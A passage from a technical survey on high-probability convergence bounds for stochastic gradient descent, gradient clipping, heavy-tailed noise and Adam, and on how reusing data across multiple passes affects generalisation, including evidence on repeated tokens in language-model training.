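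*High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) uses the conversion to estimate functions whose smoothness varies from place to place. It says the classical conversions give guarantees only in expectation, and it credits Wintenberger (2017) with opening the way to high-probability bounds of order $1/T$. This understates the older work, because Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile had already proved high-probability bounds, and years before 2017 Kakade and Tewari had proved one for strongly convex losses that is within a logarithmic factor of $1/T$.

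## Convergence of SGD when the noise shapes the path

Online-to-batch conversion bounds the average risk of the models that a one-pass run visited, but that average can be low even if the last model is bad. A convergence analysis of SGD can cover particular models because it also uses the update rule and the shape of the loss. It bounds how far the training objective is above its minimum. When every batch is fresh, that objective is the population risk, so the analysis bounds the excess risk. Madden, Dall'Anese and Becker (2021) make this point about runs shorter than one pass in *High-probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, but add that most realistic training reuses its data.

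### Noise that sets its own variance

Suppose the population risk $R$ is $\nu$-strongly convex with minimiser $w^*$, and its gradients have length at most $G$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient on batch $t$. Its noise is $u_t = \nabla R(w_{t-1}) - g_t$, which we assume has length at most 1. As before, $e_t$ is the excess risk of $w_{t-1}$.

Harvey, Liaw and Randhawa (2019), in *Simple and optimal high-probability bounds for strongly-convex stochastic gradient descent*, use the step size $\eta_t = 2/(\nu(t+1))$ and give step $t$ the weight $t$. Strong convexity bounds $e_t$ in terms of the true gradient, but SGD moves along $g_t$. The difference between the two contributes the term

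$$D_t = t\,\langle u_t,\, w_{t-1} - w^*\rangle,$$

which is a martingale difference because the past determines $w_{t-1}$. Writing $S_T$ for the sum of these terms and adding up all the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T t\,e_t \;\le\; S_T + \frac{T(G+1)^2}{\nu}.$$

Dividing by $T(T+1)/2$ turns the left side into a weighted average of the excess risks, and by convexity the same bound holds for the excess risk at the weighted average of the parameters. The last term becomes a multiple of $1/T$. The whole bound shrinks like $1/T$ only if $S_T$ grows no faster than $T$.

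The conditional variance of $D_t$ is at most $t^2\|w_{t-1}-w^*\|^2$. The distance never exceeds $2G/\nu$, but using that limit at every step gives a total variance of order $T^3$, so $S_T$ could be of order $T^{3/2}$ and the rate would be only $1/\sqrt T$. If the squared distance shrinks like $1/t$, the total variance is of order $T^2$ and the rate is $1/T$. But the distance depends on the noise, because unlucky gradients early in the run push the parameters away from $w^*$, which increases the variance of the later terms. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018), in *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent*, call this a "chicken and egg" phenomenon.

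Controlling the sum at every step breaks the circularity, because a small sum so far implies a small distance and therefore a small variance at the next step. Applying Freedman's inequality separately at each of $T$ steps replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(T/\delta)$. Peeling reduces this to about $\log((\log T)/\delta)$, which the best earlier analyses achieved. For a million steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the three logarithms are 4.6, 18.4 and 7.2. The law of the iterated logarithm rules out anything better for a bound that holds at every step, but the $1/T$ rate only requires a bound on the final sum.

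### An inequality with the martingale on both sides

The generalised Freedman inequality of Harvey and colleagues lets the bound on the variance contain the martingale. Suppose that for predictable numbers $v_t \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda D_t}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 v_t/2}\quad\text{for all }\lambda>0,$$

and let $V_T$ now be the sum of the $v_t$. If there are constants $\alpha_t \ge 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$ with

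$$V_T \le \sum_{t=1}^T \alpha_t D_t + \beta, \qquad\text{then}\qquad \Pr[S_T \ge x] \le \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{4\alpha x + 8\beta}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest $\alpha_t$. The number $v_t$ does the work of both the conditional variance and the increment bound. If $|D_t| \le c_t$ for a predictable $c_t$, then $v_t = c_t^2$ is a valid choice, so in the SGD example $v_t = t^2\|w_{t-1}-w^*\|^2$.

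Solving for $x$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S_T < 4\alpha\log\frac1\delta + \sqrt{8\beta\log\frac1\delta}.$$

This bound has the same two-term form as Freedman's inequality, with $\alpha$ in place of $b$. If $\alpha = 0$, the variance has a fixed limit $\beta$, and the bound is twice the usual $\sqrt{2\beta\log(1/\delta)}$.

Madden, Dall'Anese and Becker (2024), in *High Probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Sub-Weibull Noise*, give a short version of the proof. Take all the $\alpha_t$ equal to $\alpha$ for simplicity. Where Freedman's proof multiplies $S_n$ by $\lambda$, this one multiplies it by the slightly larger number $\lambda + c\alpha\lambda^2$. The process

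$$M_n = \exp\Big((\lambda + c\alpha\lambda^2)S_n - \tfrac12(\lambda+c\alpha\lambda^2)^2V_n\Big)$$

is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. For every $\lambda \le 1/(2\alpha)$ there is a $c$ between 1/2 and 2 for which $\tfrac12(\lambda+c\alpha\lambda^2)^2 = c\lambda^2$. With this $c$, the exponent is

$$\lambda S_n + c\lambda^2(\alpha S_n - V_n).$$

If $V_n \le \alpha S_n + \beta$, the bracket is at least $-\beta$. So when $S_n$ reaches $x$, the exponent is at least $\lambda x - 2\lambda^2\beta$, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of this event by $e^{-\lambda x + 2\lambda^2\beta}$. Setting $\lambda = x/(2\alpha x + 4\beta)$ gives the stated result. The extra multiple of $S_n$ in the exponent cancels the part of the variance that grows with $S_n$, so one application of Ville's inequality is enough.

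To use this for SGD, we need a bound on the variance in the required form. Each update pulls the parameters towards $w^*$, by an amount that strong convexity guarantees, and adds fresh noise. After $t$ steps, the pull has reduced the influence of the noise from step $i$ by a factor of about $(i/t)^4$. Working backwards through the updates therefore bounds $\|w_t - w^*\|^2$ by a weighted sum of the earlier terms $\langle u_i, w_{i-1}-w^*\rangle$, with weights of order $i^3/(\nu t^4)$, plus a fixed amount of order $1/t$. Multiplying by $t^2$ and summing over $t$ gives $\alpha$ of order $T/\nu$ and $\beta$ of order $G^2T^2/\nu^2$. With these values $S_T$ is of order $T$, and Harvey and colleagues conclude that the excess risk of the weighted average is at most

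$$O\left(\frac{G\log(1/\delta) + G^2}{\nu T}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The dependence on $\delta$ cannot be improved. For the one-dimensional risk $R(w) = w^2/2$, one can construct noise for which the excess risk is at least $\log(1/\delta)/(9T)$ with probability at least $\delta$, for small $\delta$ and a slightly different step size. This is because the final parameter is roughly normal with variance of order $1/T$, so its distance from 0 reaches a multiple of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/T}$ with probability $\delta$. The excess risk is half the square of that distance.

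### The last iterate

Harvey and colleagues prove the following bounds on the excess risk of the last model of a run, with the usual step sizes of $1/t$ for strongly convex problems and $1/\sqrt t$ for others. The upper bounds are stated with $G = \nu = 1$ and, in the second row, with an allowed region of diameter 1.

| Risk | Last model, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Worst case without noise |
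|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, bounded gradients | $O\big(\log T\,\log(1/\delta)/T\big)$ | at least $\log T/(4T)$ |
| Convex, bounded gradients | $O\big(\log T\,\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt T\big)$ | at least $\log T/(32\sqrt T)$ |

The lower bounds show that the factor $\log T$ is real and that noise does not cause it. They use functions with kinks, built for a particular $T$ in $T$ dimensions, on which even exact gradient descent performs badly. In the convex example, the function value rises at each of the first $T$ steps. Averaging the last $k$ models reduces $\log T$ in the lower bounds to $\log(T/k)$. Averaging a fixed fraction of the run therefore removes the growing factor, while averaging the last ten models in a run of a million steps barely helps. For strongly convex risks, averaging the last half achieves $O(\log(1/\delta)/T)$.

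The proof for the last model starts from this result for the last half. It then bounds the distance between the later models, since models that are close together have similar risks when the gradients are bounded. Both parts lead to martingales whose variance depends on their own past, so both use the generalised inequality.

Two changes to the setting remove the factor $\log T$ for the last model. According to Harvey and colleagues, Jain and colleagues achieved $O(1/T)$ with high probability by choosing the step sizes according to a known $T$, and also proved that no schedule makes every model along the way optimal without such knowledge. The other change is to assume that the risk is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Madden and colleagues prove a last-model bound of order $\log(1/\delta)/T$ for smooth risks with Gaussian-like noise. They replace strong convexity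 with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition,

$$\|\nabla R(w)\|^2 \ge 2\nu\,\big(R(w) - R(w^*)\big),$$

which some non-convex functions satisfy. It requires steep gradients wherever the risk is high, so it rules out bad local minima.

Training several models and keeping the best would avoid this work, but it takes far more data. Expected-value bounds and Markov's inequality are enough to show that at least one of ten runs is very likely to be good, but not which one. Harvey and colleagues point out that estimating a risk to within $1/T$ by Hoeffding's inequality takes on the order of $T^2$ samples, whereas the SGD run itself uses $T$. For a run of 10,000 steps, the comparison would need about 100 million fresh examples.

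### When one model fits every example

The $1/T$ rate above depends on strong convexity. In *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026) obtain the same rate for merely convex losses by assuming interpolation instead, which means that a single $w^*$ minimises the loss on every possible example. They also assume each loss is $H$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $H$ times the distance moved.

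Suppose that SGD starts at distance $r$ from $w^*$, uses one example $z_t$ per step and has step size $1/H$. Write $a_t = \ell(w_{t-1},z_t) - \ell(w^*,z_t)$ for the excess loss on that example, which is never negative under interpolation. Smoothness and convexity give

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \|w_{t-1}-w^*\|^2 - \frac2H\,a_t .$$

So no step can increase the distance to $w^*$, whatever the data. Summing over $n$ steps shows that the excess losses total at most $m = Hr^2/2$ for any $n$.

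What remains is to get from the observed excess losses to the excess risks $e_t$. The difference $D_t = e_t - a_t$ is the martingale difference that Kakade and Tewari used. Because the parameters stay within distance $r$ of $w^*$, smoothness keeps each $a_t$ between 0 and $m$. This provides an increment bound without any assumption about the loss range. It also bounds the variance, since $a_t^2 \le m\,a_t$ and therefore

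$$\mathbb E\big[D_t^2\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\big] \le m\,e_t .$$

The total variance is at most $m$ times $E = \sum_t e_t$, which is the quantity we want to bound. Freedman's supermartingale with the fixed value $\lambda = 3/(4m)$ then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^n D_t \le \frac12E + \frac43\,m\log\frac1\delta .$$

Since $E = \sum_t a_t + \sum_t D_t$, moving $\tfrac12E$ to the left side leads to

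$$\frac En \le \left(1 + \frac43\log\frac1\delta\right)\frac{Hr^2}{n},$$

and by convexity the averaged parameters satisfy the same bound. No peeling is necessary, because this value of $\lambda$ does not depend on how large the variance turns out to be. For $\delta = 0.01$ the bound is $7.1\,Hr^2/n$. Taking expected values in the same argument gives $Hr^2/(2n)$ for the average over possible runs, and Markov's inequality would turn that into $50\,Hr^2/n$.

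Strong convexity makes the expected excess risk of the last model shrink exponentially, but high-probability bounds are worse here. Suppose only one example in 100 has a nonzero gradient at the starting point. There is about a 5% chance that the first 300 examples include none of these, which leaves SGD where it started. Galli and colleagues use this kind of event to prove that no bound holding for all $n$ and $\delta$ can shrink exponentially in $n$ while depending on $\delta$ only through a power of $\log(1/\delta)$. Their own bound has a factor $\delta^{-p}$, for any chosen $p$ between 0 and 1, and reducing $p$ reduces the exponential rate proportionally.

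Interpolation is a strong assumption when it covers the whole population. Galli and colleagues motivate it with large models that fit their training data perfectly, but fitting a finite training set is much easier than fitting every future example. The population assumption fails for language because the same context can have several continuations, and no model can minimise the loss on all of them. The paper also extends the convex result to noise of size $\sigma_*$ at the optimum, which adds a term of order $\sigma_*r\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. With $H = r = 1$, a million steps and $\delta = 0.01$, this term dominates the bound unless $\sigma_*$ is below about 0.0003.

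### Steps without a hard limit

So far every gradient or loss has been bounded, either by assumption or by the geometry, but gradient noise often is not. Consider a sum of 10,000 martingale differences, each with variance 1. If the terms are bounded by a small number, Freedman's inequality with $\delta = 0.01$ limits the sum to little more than 303. If instead each term has a one-in-a-million chance of being 1,000 and is otherwise close to 0, the variance is still 1, but the chance of at least one jump in the run is about 1%. The bound can therefore be no smaller than about 1,000. In general, a variance assumption alone allows deviations of order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$.

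The usual way to study such sums is truncation, which replaces every term above a chosen level $c$ with zero. For an upper bound on the sum, removing large positive terms only lowers the conditional means, so the supermartingale argument still works with $c$ in place of $b$. But the failure probability must then include the probability that truncation changed any term. With variance 1 and 10,000 steps, keeping that added probability below 0.005 requires $c \approx 1{,}400$, and the linear term of Freedman's inequality then exceeds 2,000, which is worse than the 1,000 that Chebyshev's inequality gives directly.

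Dzhaparidze and van Zanten leave the terms alone and change the variance instead. In the form that Yüksel, Even and Flammarion (2024), in *Long-Context Linear System Identification*, quote, the inequality uses

$$V_n^c = V_n + \sum_{t=1}^n D_t^2\,\mathbf 1\{|D_t| > c\}$$

and bounds the probability that $S_n \ge x$ while $V_n^c \le v$ by $\exp\big(-x^2/(2(v+cx))\big)$. Here the freely chosen threshold $c$ replaces $b$, and the square of each larger jump counts as extra variance. A single jump of 1,000 adds a million to a total that would otherwise be 10,000. The dependence on $\delta$ looks as good as before, but it gets worse once one adds the probability that $V_n^c$ exceeds $v$.

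Yüksel and colleagues use this inequality to study how well one can learn a system whose next state depends linearly on several earlier states, with Gaussian-like noise. Their analysis has the same circular dependence as SGD, with $V_n^c$ at most a multiple of $S_n$. They handle it by peeling, which adds a double logarithm to their bound.

### Noise with stretched tails

A stronger assumption about the tails gives logarithmic dependence on $\delta$ without changing the algorithm. A random variable $X$ is sub-Weibull with scale $K$ and tail parameter $\theta$ if

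$$\mathbb E\exp\big((|X|/K)^{1/\theta}\big) \le 2,$$

which implies that $\Pr[|X| \ge s] \le 2\exp(-(s/K)^{1/\theta})$. Gaussian-like tails correspond to $\theta = 1/2$ and exponential tails to $\theta = 1$. For $\theta > 1$ the expected value of $e^{\lambda X}$ can be infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so the exponential method fails at its first step.

Madden and colleagues truncate each term at its scale times $\log(T/\delta)^\theta$. All $T$ terms stay below this level with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Let $K_t$ be the scale of $D_t$ given the past, and suppose that it never exceeds a fixed number $K$. For $\theta > 1$ their inequality is

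$$\Pr\Big[\text{for some }n:\ S_n\ge x\ \text{ and }\ a\sum_{t=1}^nK_t^2\le v\Big] \le e^{-\lambda x+\lambda^2v/2} + 2\delta \quad\text{for } 0\le\lambda\le\frac{1}{2K\log(T/\delta)^{\theta-1}},$$

where $a$ depends on $\theta$ and, weakly, on $T/\delta$. In Freedman's proof $b$ limits how large a $\lambda$ is useful, so the quantity that replaces it here is $2K\log(T/\delta)^{\theta-1}$. It grows slowly with the length of the run. Madden and colleagues also prove a version in which the variance bound may contain the martingale.

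For $\theta = 2$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the constant $a$ is about 1,900, while the variance of such a term is at most $48K_t^2$. The main term of the resulting bound is therefore more than six times as large as Freedman's inequality would give with a variance of $48K_t^2$.

They apply the inequality to SGD on smooth risks that need not be convex. The noise enters through the products $\langle\nabla R(w_{t-1}), u_t\rangle$, whose scale is proportional to the length of the true gradient. The total variance is then a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The same sum is what the proof is trying to bound, so part of it moves to the left side, as in the interpolation argument. Write $L$ for $\log(1/\delta)$. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, a weighted average of the squared gradient lengths is then, with high probability, at most

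$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\;O\Big(L^{2\theta}\log T + L\,(L+\log T)^{\max\{0,\theta-1\}}\Big).$$

The power $2\theta$ comes from the squared norm of the noise, which also appears in the analysis of each step, not from the martingale. For $\theta > 1/2$, the proof needs a fixed bound on the norm of the true gradients, because otherwise the scales $K_t$ would be unbounded.

This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones. A small gradient means the model is near a stationary point of the population risk, which may be a poor local minimum. The bound also doesn't identify which model has the small gradient. To find such a model, Madden and colleagues randomly pick a number of visited models proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$, estimate the gradient of each on extra samples, and keep the model with the smallest estimate.

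### Clipping the gradients

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $M$ to length $M$ before the update. This bounds the increments, but it also biases the gradient, so its expected value is no longer the gradient of the population risk.

In the example with 10,000 terms of variance 1, clipping at $c$ shifts each mean by at most $1/c$, for a total bias of at most $10{,}000/c$. The linear term of Freedman's inequality is $\tfrac c3\log(1/\delta)$. The two are equal at $c \approx 81$, where each is about 124. Adding the main term of 303 gives a limit of about 550 on the clipped sum, whereas the limit without clipping could not be below 1,000. The advantage grows as $\delta$ shrinks, because the clipped bound grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ and the unclipped one like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$.

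Clipping works even when the variance is infinite. Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Stochastic Nonsmooth Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noises*, assume only that the $p$-th moment of the noise is at most $\sigma^p$, for some $p$ between 1 and 2. For a convex risk with true gradients of length at most $G$, they set the threshold to the larger of $2G$ and $\sigma T^{1/p}$. The average of the visited parameters then has an excess risk of order

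$$\log\frac1\delta\,\max\left\{\frac{G}{\sqrt T},\ \frac{\sigma}{T^{(p-1)/p}}\right\}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This threshold balances the errors. The bias per step is of order $\sigma^pM^{1-p}$, which for $M = \sigma T^{1/p}$ equals $\sigma/T^{(p-1)/p}$, and both terms of Freedman's inequality have the same order in $T$ after division by $T$.

No method that uses only gradients can improve the power of $T$, so heavy tails slow convergence even with clipping. Halving the error takes four times as many steps at $p = 2$ and eight times as many at $p = 1.5$. For strongly convex risks the rate improves to $T^{-2(p-1)/p}$, but the dependence on $\delta$ becomes $\log^2(1/\delta)$. Liu and Zhou also show that when $\sigma$ is unknown, any guess keeps the rate in $T$. A guess that is too low by a factor of 2 multiplies one term of the bound by $2^{2p}$, which is at most 16.

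Acceleration uses momentum to speed up gradient descent, and momentum can amplify large gradient errors. El Bakkali El Kadi and Gorbunov (2026), in *Acceleration Survives Heavy Tails and Generalized Smoothness*, show that clipping makes it safe for convex risks under the same moment assumption. They also allow the curvature to grow with the gradient, up to $H_0 + H_1\|\nabla R(w)\|$. A preliminary phase of ordinary clipped SGD brings the risk low enough for the curvature to stay near $H_0$. From a point within distance $r$ of the minimiser, $T$ accelerated steps then reach an excess risk of

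$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{H_0r^2}{T^2} + \frac{\sigma r}{T^{(p-1)/p}}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms of $T$ and $1/\delta$. The preliminary phase avoids a factor that could be exponential in $H_1r$ in a more direct argument.

Acceleration improves only the first term. The second term is the same as without momentum, and it dominates in long runs unless the noise is very small. The hidden logarithmic factors are also large. Clipping prevents any gradient from moving the main sequence of parameters by more than $r/(8\log(4T/\delta))$. For a million steps and $\delta = 0.01$, this limit is $r/158$, and the proof divides the standard step weights by at least $192 \times 158^2$, or about 4.8 million.

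### Adam

Most neural networks are trained with Adam or a close relative instead of plain SGD. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ is now a running average of that coordinate's squared gradients. In *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients*, Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse Adam without any tail assumption. They assume only that the stochastic gradients are unbiased and have a finite conditional second moment, which may grow with the risk and the true gradient. The curvature may also grow with the size of the gradient, but more slowly than its square.

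Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ plays the role of $b$. In this setting the newest squared gradient has weight $1/T$ in $v_t$, so a gradient is at most $\sqrt T$ times as large as $\sqrt{v_t}$. Since the base step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, one gradient can move a parameter by at most a fixed amount, however large the gradient is, if we ignore momentum. This keeps the whole path in a region where the curvature is bounded, with only logarithmic dependence on $\delta$.

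But the goal is to show that the true gradients are small, and this requires an upper limit on the denominators. When only the second moment is known, Markov's inequality limits $v_t$ to a multiple of $1/\delta$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ to a multiple of $1/\sqrt\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared length of the true gradient for a model with $d$ parameters is therefore at most

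$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt T}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta} + \frac{d}{\sqrt T}\Big)\right).$$

Jin and colleagues show that the factor $1/\sqrt\delta$ is unavoidable under their assumptions. In their example, a rare spike raises the denominator of Adam's update so much that Adam makes little progress for a constant fraction of the run. Earlier bounds for Adam had a power of $\log(1/\delta)$ instead, but they assumed bounded noise or much lighter tails.

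The following table shows how much the leading term of each bound grows when $\delta$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

| Setting | What limits a single step | Dependence on $\delta$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman, known variance | increment bound $b$ | $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ | 1.4 times |
| SGD, strongly convex (Harvey and colleagues) | distance to $w^*$ | $\log(1/\delta)$ | 2 times |
| Clipped SGD, convex (Liu and Zhou) | clipping threshold | $\log(1/\delta)$ | 2 times |
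| SGD, sub-Weibull noise with $\theta=2$ (Madden and colleagues) | tail assumption and truncation | $\log^4(1/\delta)$ | 16 times |
| Adam, second moments only (Jin and colleagues) | division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ | $1/\sqrt\delta$ | 10 times |
| Markov's inequality | nothing | $1/\delta$ | 100 times |

### Which assumptions fit deep networks

The noise assumptions are the most plausible part of these results. Madden and colleagues cite tests by Panigrahi and colleagues in which the gradient noise looked Gaussian for batches of 4,096 examples but not for batches of 32. For batches of 256, it looked Gaussian at first but not later in training. Other researchers fitted distributions with infinite variance to gradient noise, but Madden and colleagues noted in 2021 that none of them had shown the variance to be infinite. Language-model training commonly uses large batches and clipping, which both make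 the noise easier to handle.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the last-iterate, interpolation, clipping and acceleration theorems above do not apply directly. The PL condition can partly replace convexity. It holds near the random starting point for sufficiently wide networks, and in large regions for networks with only linear layers, but nobody has established it along the training path of a large language model.

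The Adam theorem does not need convexity, but its setting is far from practice in other ways. The running average of squared gradients must have a memory as long as the run. For 100,000 steps, this means a decay parameter of 0.99999. A common default is 0.999, which gives a memory of about 1,000 steps. The factor $d$ is a bigger obstacle. With a billion parameters, 100,000 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the ratio $d/\sqrt{\delta T}$ is about 30 million, ignoring constants.

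Smoothness is harder to judge. Madden and colleagues proved that their smoothness and bounded-gradient conditions hold for a two-layer network with a fixed output layer and suitable activation functions. The conditions also hold for any smooth network whose parameters stay in a bounded region. But Patel and colleagues constructed a neural network example that violates even the generalised condition in which curvature grows in proportion to the gradient. Using much weaker assumptions, they proved that SGD almost surely either converges to a stationary point or has parameters that diverge to infinity. Their theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't provide a bound for a run of any particular length.

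## Why the argument fails when data are reused

The one-pass argument requires each batch to be fresh. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on the data in every batch, so the pre-update losses no longer give an unbiased estimate of the population risk. The effect of reuse on the model itself depends on the problem. In some convex problems a single extra pass greatly increases the population risk, while in language-model training a second pass is often nearly as useful as new data.

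### A dataset of two examples

Suppose that each data point $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the model is a single number $w$, and the loss is $(w-z)^2$. The population risk is $R(w) = w^2 + 1$, so the best model is $w = 0$. With step size 1/4, each SGD step moves $w$ halfway towards the current example. If step $t$ uses the example $z$, the difference between the risk and the pre-update loss is

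$$D_t = R(w_{t-1}) - (w_{t-1} - z)^2 = 2\,w_{t-1}\,z .$$

Training starts at $w_0 = 0$ and makes one pass over two examples, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Then $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = z_1z_2$. Given $z_1$, $D_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so its conditional mean is zero. The pass ends at $w_2 = z_1/4 + z_2/2$.

The second pass begins with $z_1$ again, which gives

$$D_3 = 2\,w_2\,z_1 = \tfrac12 + z_1z_2 .$$

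The record already contains both examples, so $D_3$ is no longer random. It is $3/2$ if the examples agree and $-1/2$ if they differ, and its mean over all datasets is $1/2$. For instance, if both examples are $+1$, the model $w_2 = 3/4$ has a risk of $25/16$, but its loss on $z_1$ is only $1/16$. The other premises still hold, since the past determines $w_2$ and the loss stays below 4. The mean of $D_t$ rises towards $2/3$ with further passes, so they do not average the error away.

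Sampling with replacement restores a martingale, but for the empirical risk rather than the population risk. Suppose each step draws one of the $n$ training examples uniformly at random, and the record includes the whole training set from the start. Given the record, the expected loss on the drawn example is the empirical risk $\hat R(w_{t-1})$. The difference $\hat R(w_{t-1}) - \hat\ell_t$ therefore has conditional mean zero, and Freedman's inequality applies for any number of steps. It bounds the average empirical risk of the visited models. If both examples are $+1$, the run converges to $w = 1$, where the empirical risk is 0 and the population risk is 2.

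Shuffling the examples before each pass doesn't achieve even this. By the last step of a pass, the record determines which example is left.

### One extra pass can ruin a good model

*Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that reusing data can harm the model itself as well as the estimate of its risk. The paper assumes that the loss is convex, possibly with kinks, that its gradients have bounded length, and that the parameters stay in a bounded region. In this setting, one pass with a step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate.

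If the run continues for $K$ passes in total, with $2 \le K \le n$ and $T = nK$ steps, the worst-case excess population risk is of order

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt T\Big\}.$$

The lower bound holds with probability at least 1/2 on a problem with about $512n$ parameters, whatever the order of the examples in each pass. Averaging the models over any final stretch of the run doesn't help. The upper bound holds in expectation and has an extra term $\eta T/n$, which is no larger than $\eta\sqrt T$ for up to $n$ passes.

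With $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$ and two passes, $\eta\sqrt T$ equals $\sqrt2$, so the excess risk no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. The table shows the orders of magnitude for $n = 10{,}000$, with all constants dropped.

| Passes | Step size | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0006, the best choice | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.00003, the best choice | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001, the best choice | 0.02 |

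The best constant step size for $T$ steps is of order $T^{-3/4}$, which gives an excess risk of order $T^{-1/4}$. Matching the one-pass rate takes about $n$ passes with very small steps.

With the dropped constants restored, the proof shows that two passes with $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$ in a ball of radius 1 give an excess risk of at least about 0.006. This lower bound is small, though it does not shrink with more data.

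### How the construction works

Each example is a random subset of a collection of more than $2^n$ directions and includes each one with probability 1/2. The main part of the loss is flat near the origin and rises only when $w$ moves far enough along a direction in the example's subset. Because there are so many directions, with probability at least 1/2 some direction $u_0$ belongs to none of the $n$ training examples. Moving far enough along $u_0$ then raises this part of the loss on the half of new examples that contain $u_0$, but not on the training set.

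The loss also includes a small term with many kinks at the origin. Several gradients are valid at a kink, including zero. During the first pass every gradient is zero and the model stays at the origin, which is optimal. Once the run has seen all the examples, the kinks supply gradients that push $w$ along $u_0$. $T$ perpendicular steps of length $\eta$ cover a distance of $\eta\sqrt T$, which explains the $\eta\sqrt T$ term in the bound.

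An ordinary gradient depends only on the current parameters and the current example. The proof therefore stores past examples in tiny changes to the parameters and uses a loss designed so that its gradients decode them. This method fails in the first pass because a direction missing from every example so far still appears in the next one with probability 1/2.

Sampling with replacement only delays the problem. After about $n\log n$ steps, there is a probability of 1/2 that the run has used every example, and the same bounds then apply. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is about 92,000 steps, or roughly nine passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how quickly the damage develops during the second pass, since their lower bound applies only from the end of that pass.

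### Good on new data, bad on the training data

The same paper shows that one-pass SGD can end with an empirical risk that exceeds the minimum by order $\eta\sqrt n$, which is again a constant at $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$. Yet the same model's population risk is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible. The model does worse on its training examples than on new ones, so its generalisation gap is large and negative.

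This construction reverses the previous one. Each example now contains a given direction with probability $1/(4n^2)$, but there are so many directions that some typically belong to all of the first $n/16$ examples. The run stays at the origin until it has seen those examples, then moves along one such direction. With high probability, no later example contains that direction, so all the pre-update losses are low. The loss on new data is low for the same reason. But the final model does badly on all of the first $n/16$ examples.

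"Training loss" can mean two quantities that differ sharply here. The average pre-update loss, which online-to-batch conversion uses, is low, but the final model's empirical risk is high. The model is nearly optimal despite its large generalisation gap, the opposite of the coin-tossing spam filter. Bounding the gap therefore cannot explain why the model does well under one-pass SGD. From the second pass on, the gap-based bounds become tight, and the online-to-batch argument no longer applies.

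### When more passes help

The lower bound describes the worst convex problem, and reusing data works far better on many others. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) study linear regression, where the squared loss is smooth. They ask how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match $K$ passes over $n$ examples. If the inputs vary in every direction and $K$ is much smaller than $\log n$, the dataset would have to be almost exactly $K$ times larger, so each extra pass helps nearly as much as $n$ fresh examples. For much larger $K$, this factor levels off at a multiple of $\log n$. With a million examples whose inputs vary equally in all directions, the limit is about 3.5 times the original data.

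In this case, the extra passes make up for a weakness of the optimiser. One pass with a constant step size has an excess risk of order $(\log n)/n$, while the best achievable order with the same data is $1/n$. More passes remove the logarithm, after which further passes don't help. Decaying the step size removes most of the logarithm in one pass, so repeating the data can then reduce the excess risk by at most a constant factor.

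*Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* by Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) goes further by allowing non-convex models. It assumes squared loss, smoothness, the PL condition from the previous section and a minimum population risk of zero. It also assumes that only a few training examples have large errors after the first pass. Its bound on the excess risk is of order $1/n$ after one pass and $1/n^2$ after about $n$ passes, up to logarithmic factors.

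Comparing the two upper bounds shows a benefit from more passes only if the one-pass bound is tight, and here it isn't. When the minimum risk is zero, the squared-loss gradients shrink as the model improves, and so does their noise. A standard one-pass argument with a constant step size then gives an expected risk that falls exponentially in $n$, which is better than $1/n^2$. The theorem shows that many passes are safe under these assumptions, but not that they are better than one.

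### Repeated text in language-model training

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained language models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over web text and measured their loss on held-out text. They define the value of a repeated token as the number of fresh tokens that would have reduced the loss as much. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens.

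Repeated tokens become less valuable with further passes. On average, they are worth half as much as fresh ones after about $2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$ passes, where $D/N$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. This is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10.6 at 300.

Chai and Xiong also fit the cost of repetition compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens. In bits per byte of text, it is about

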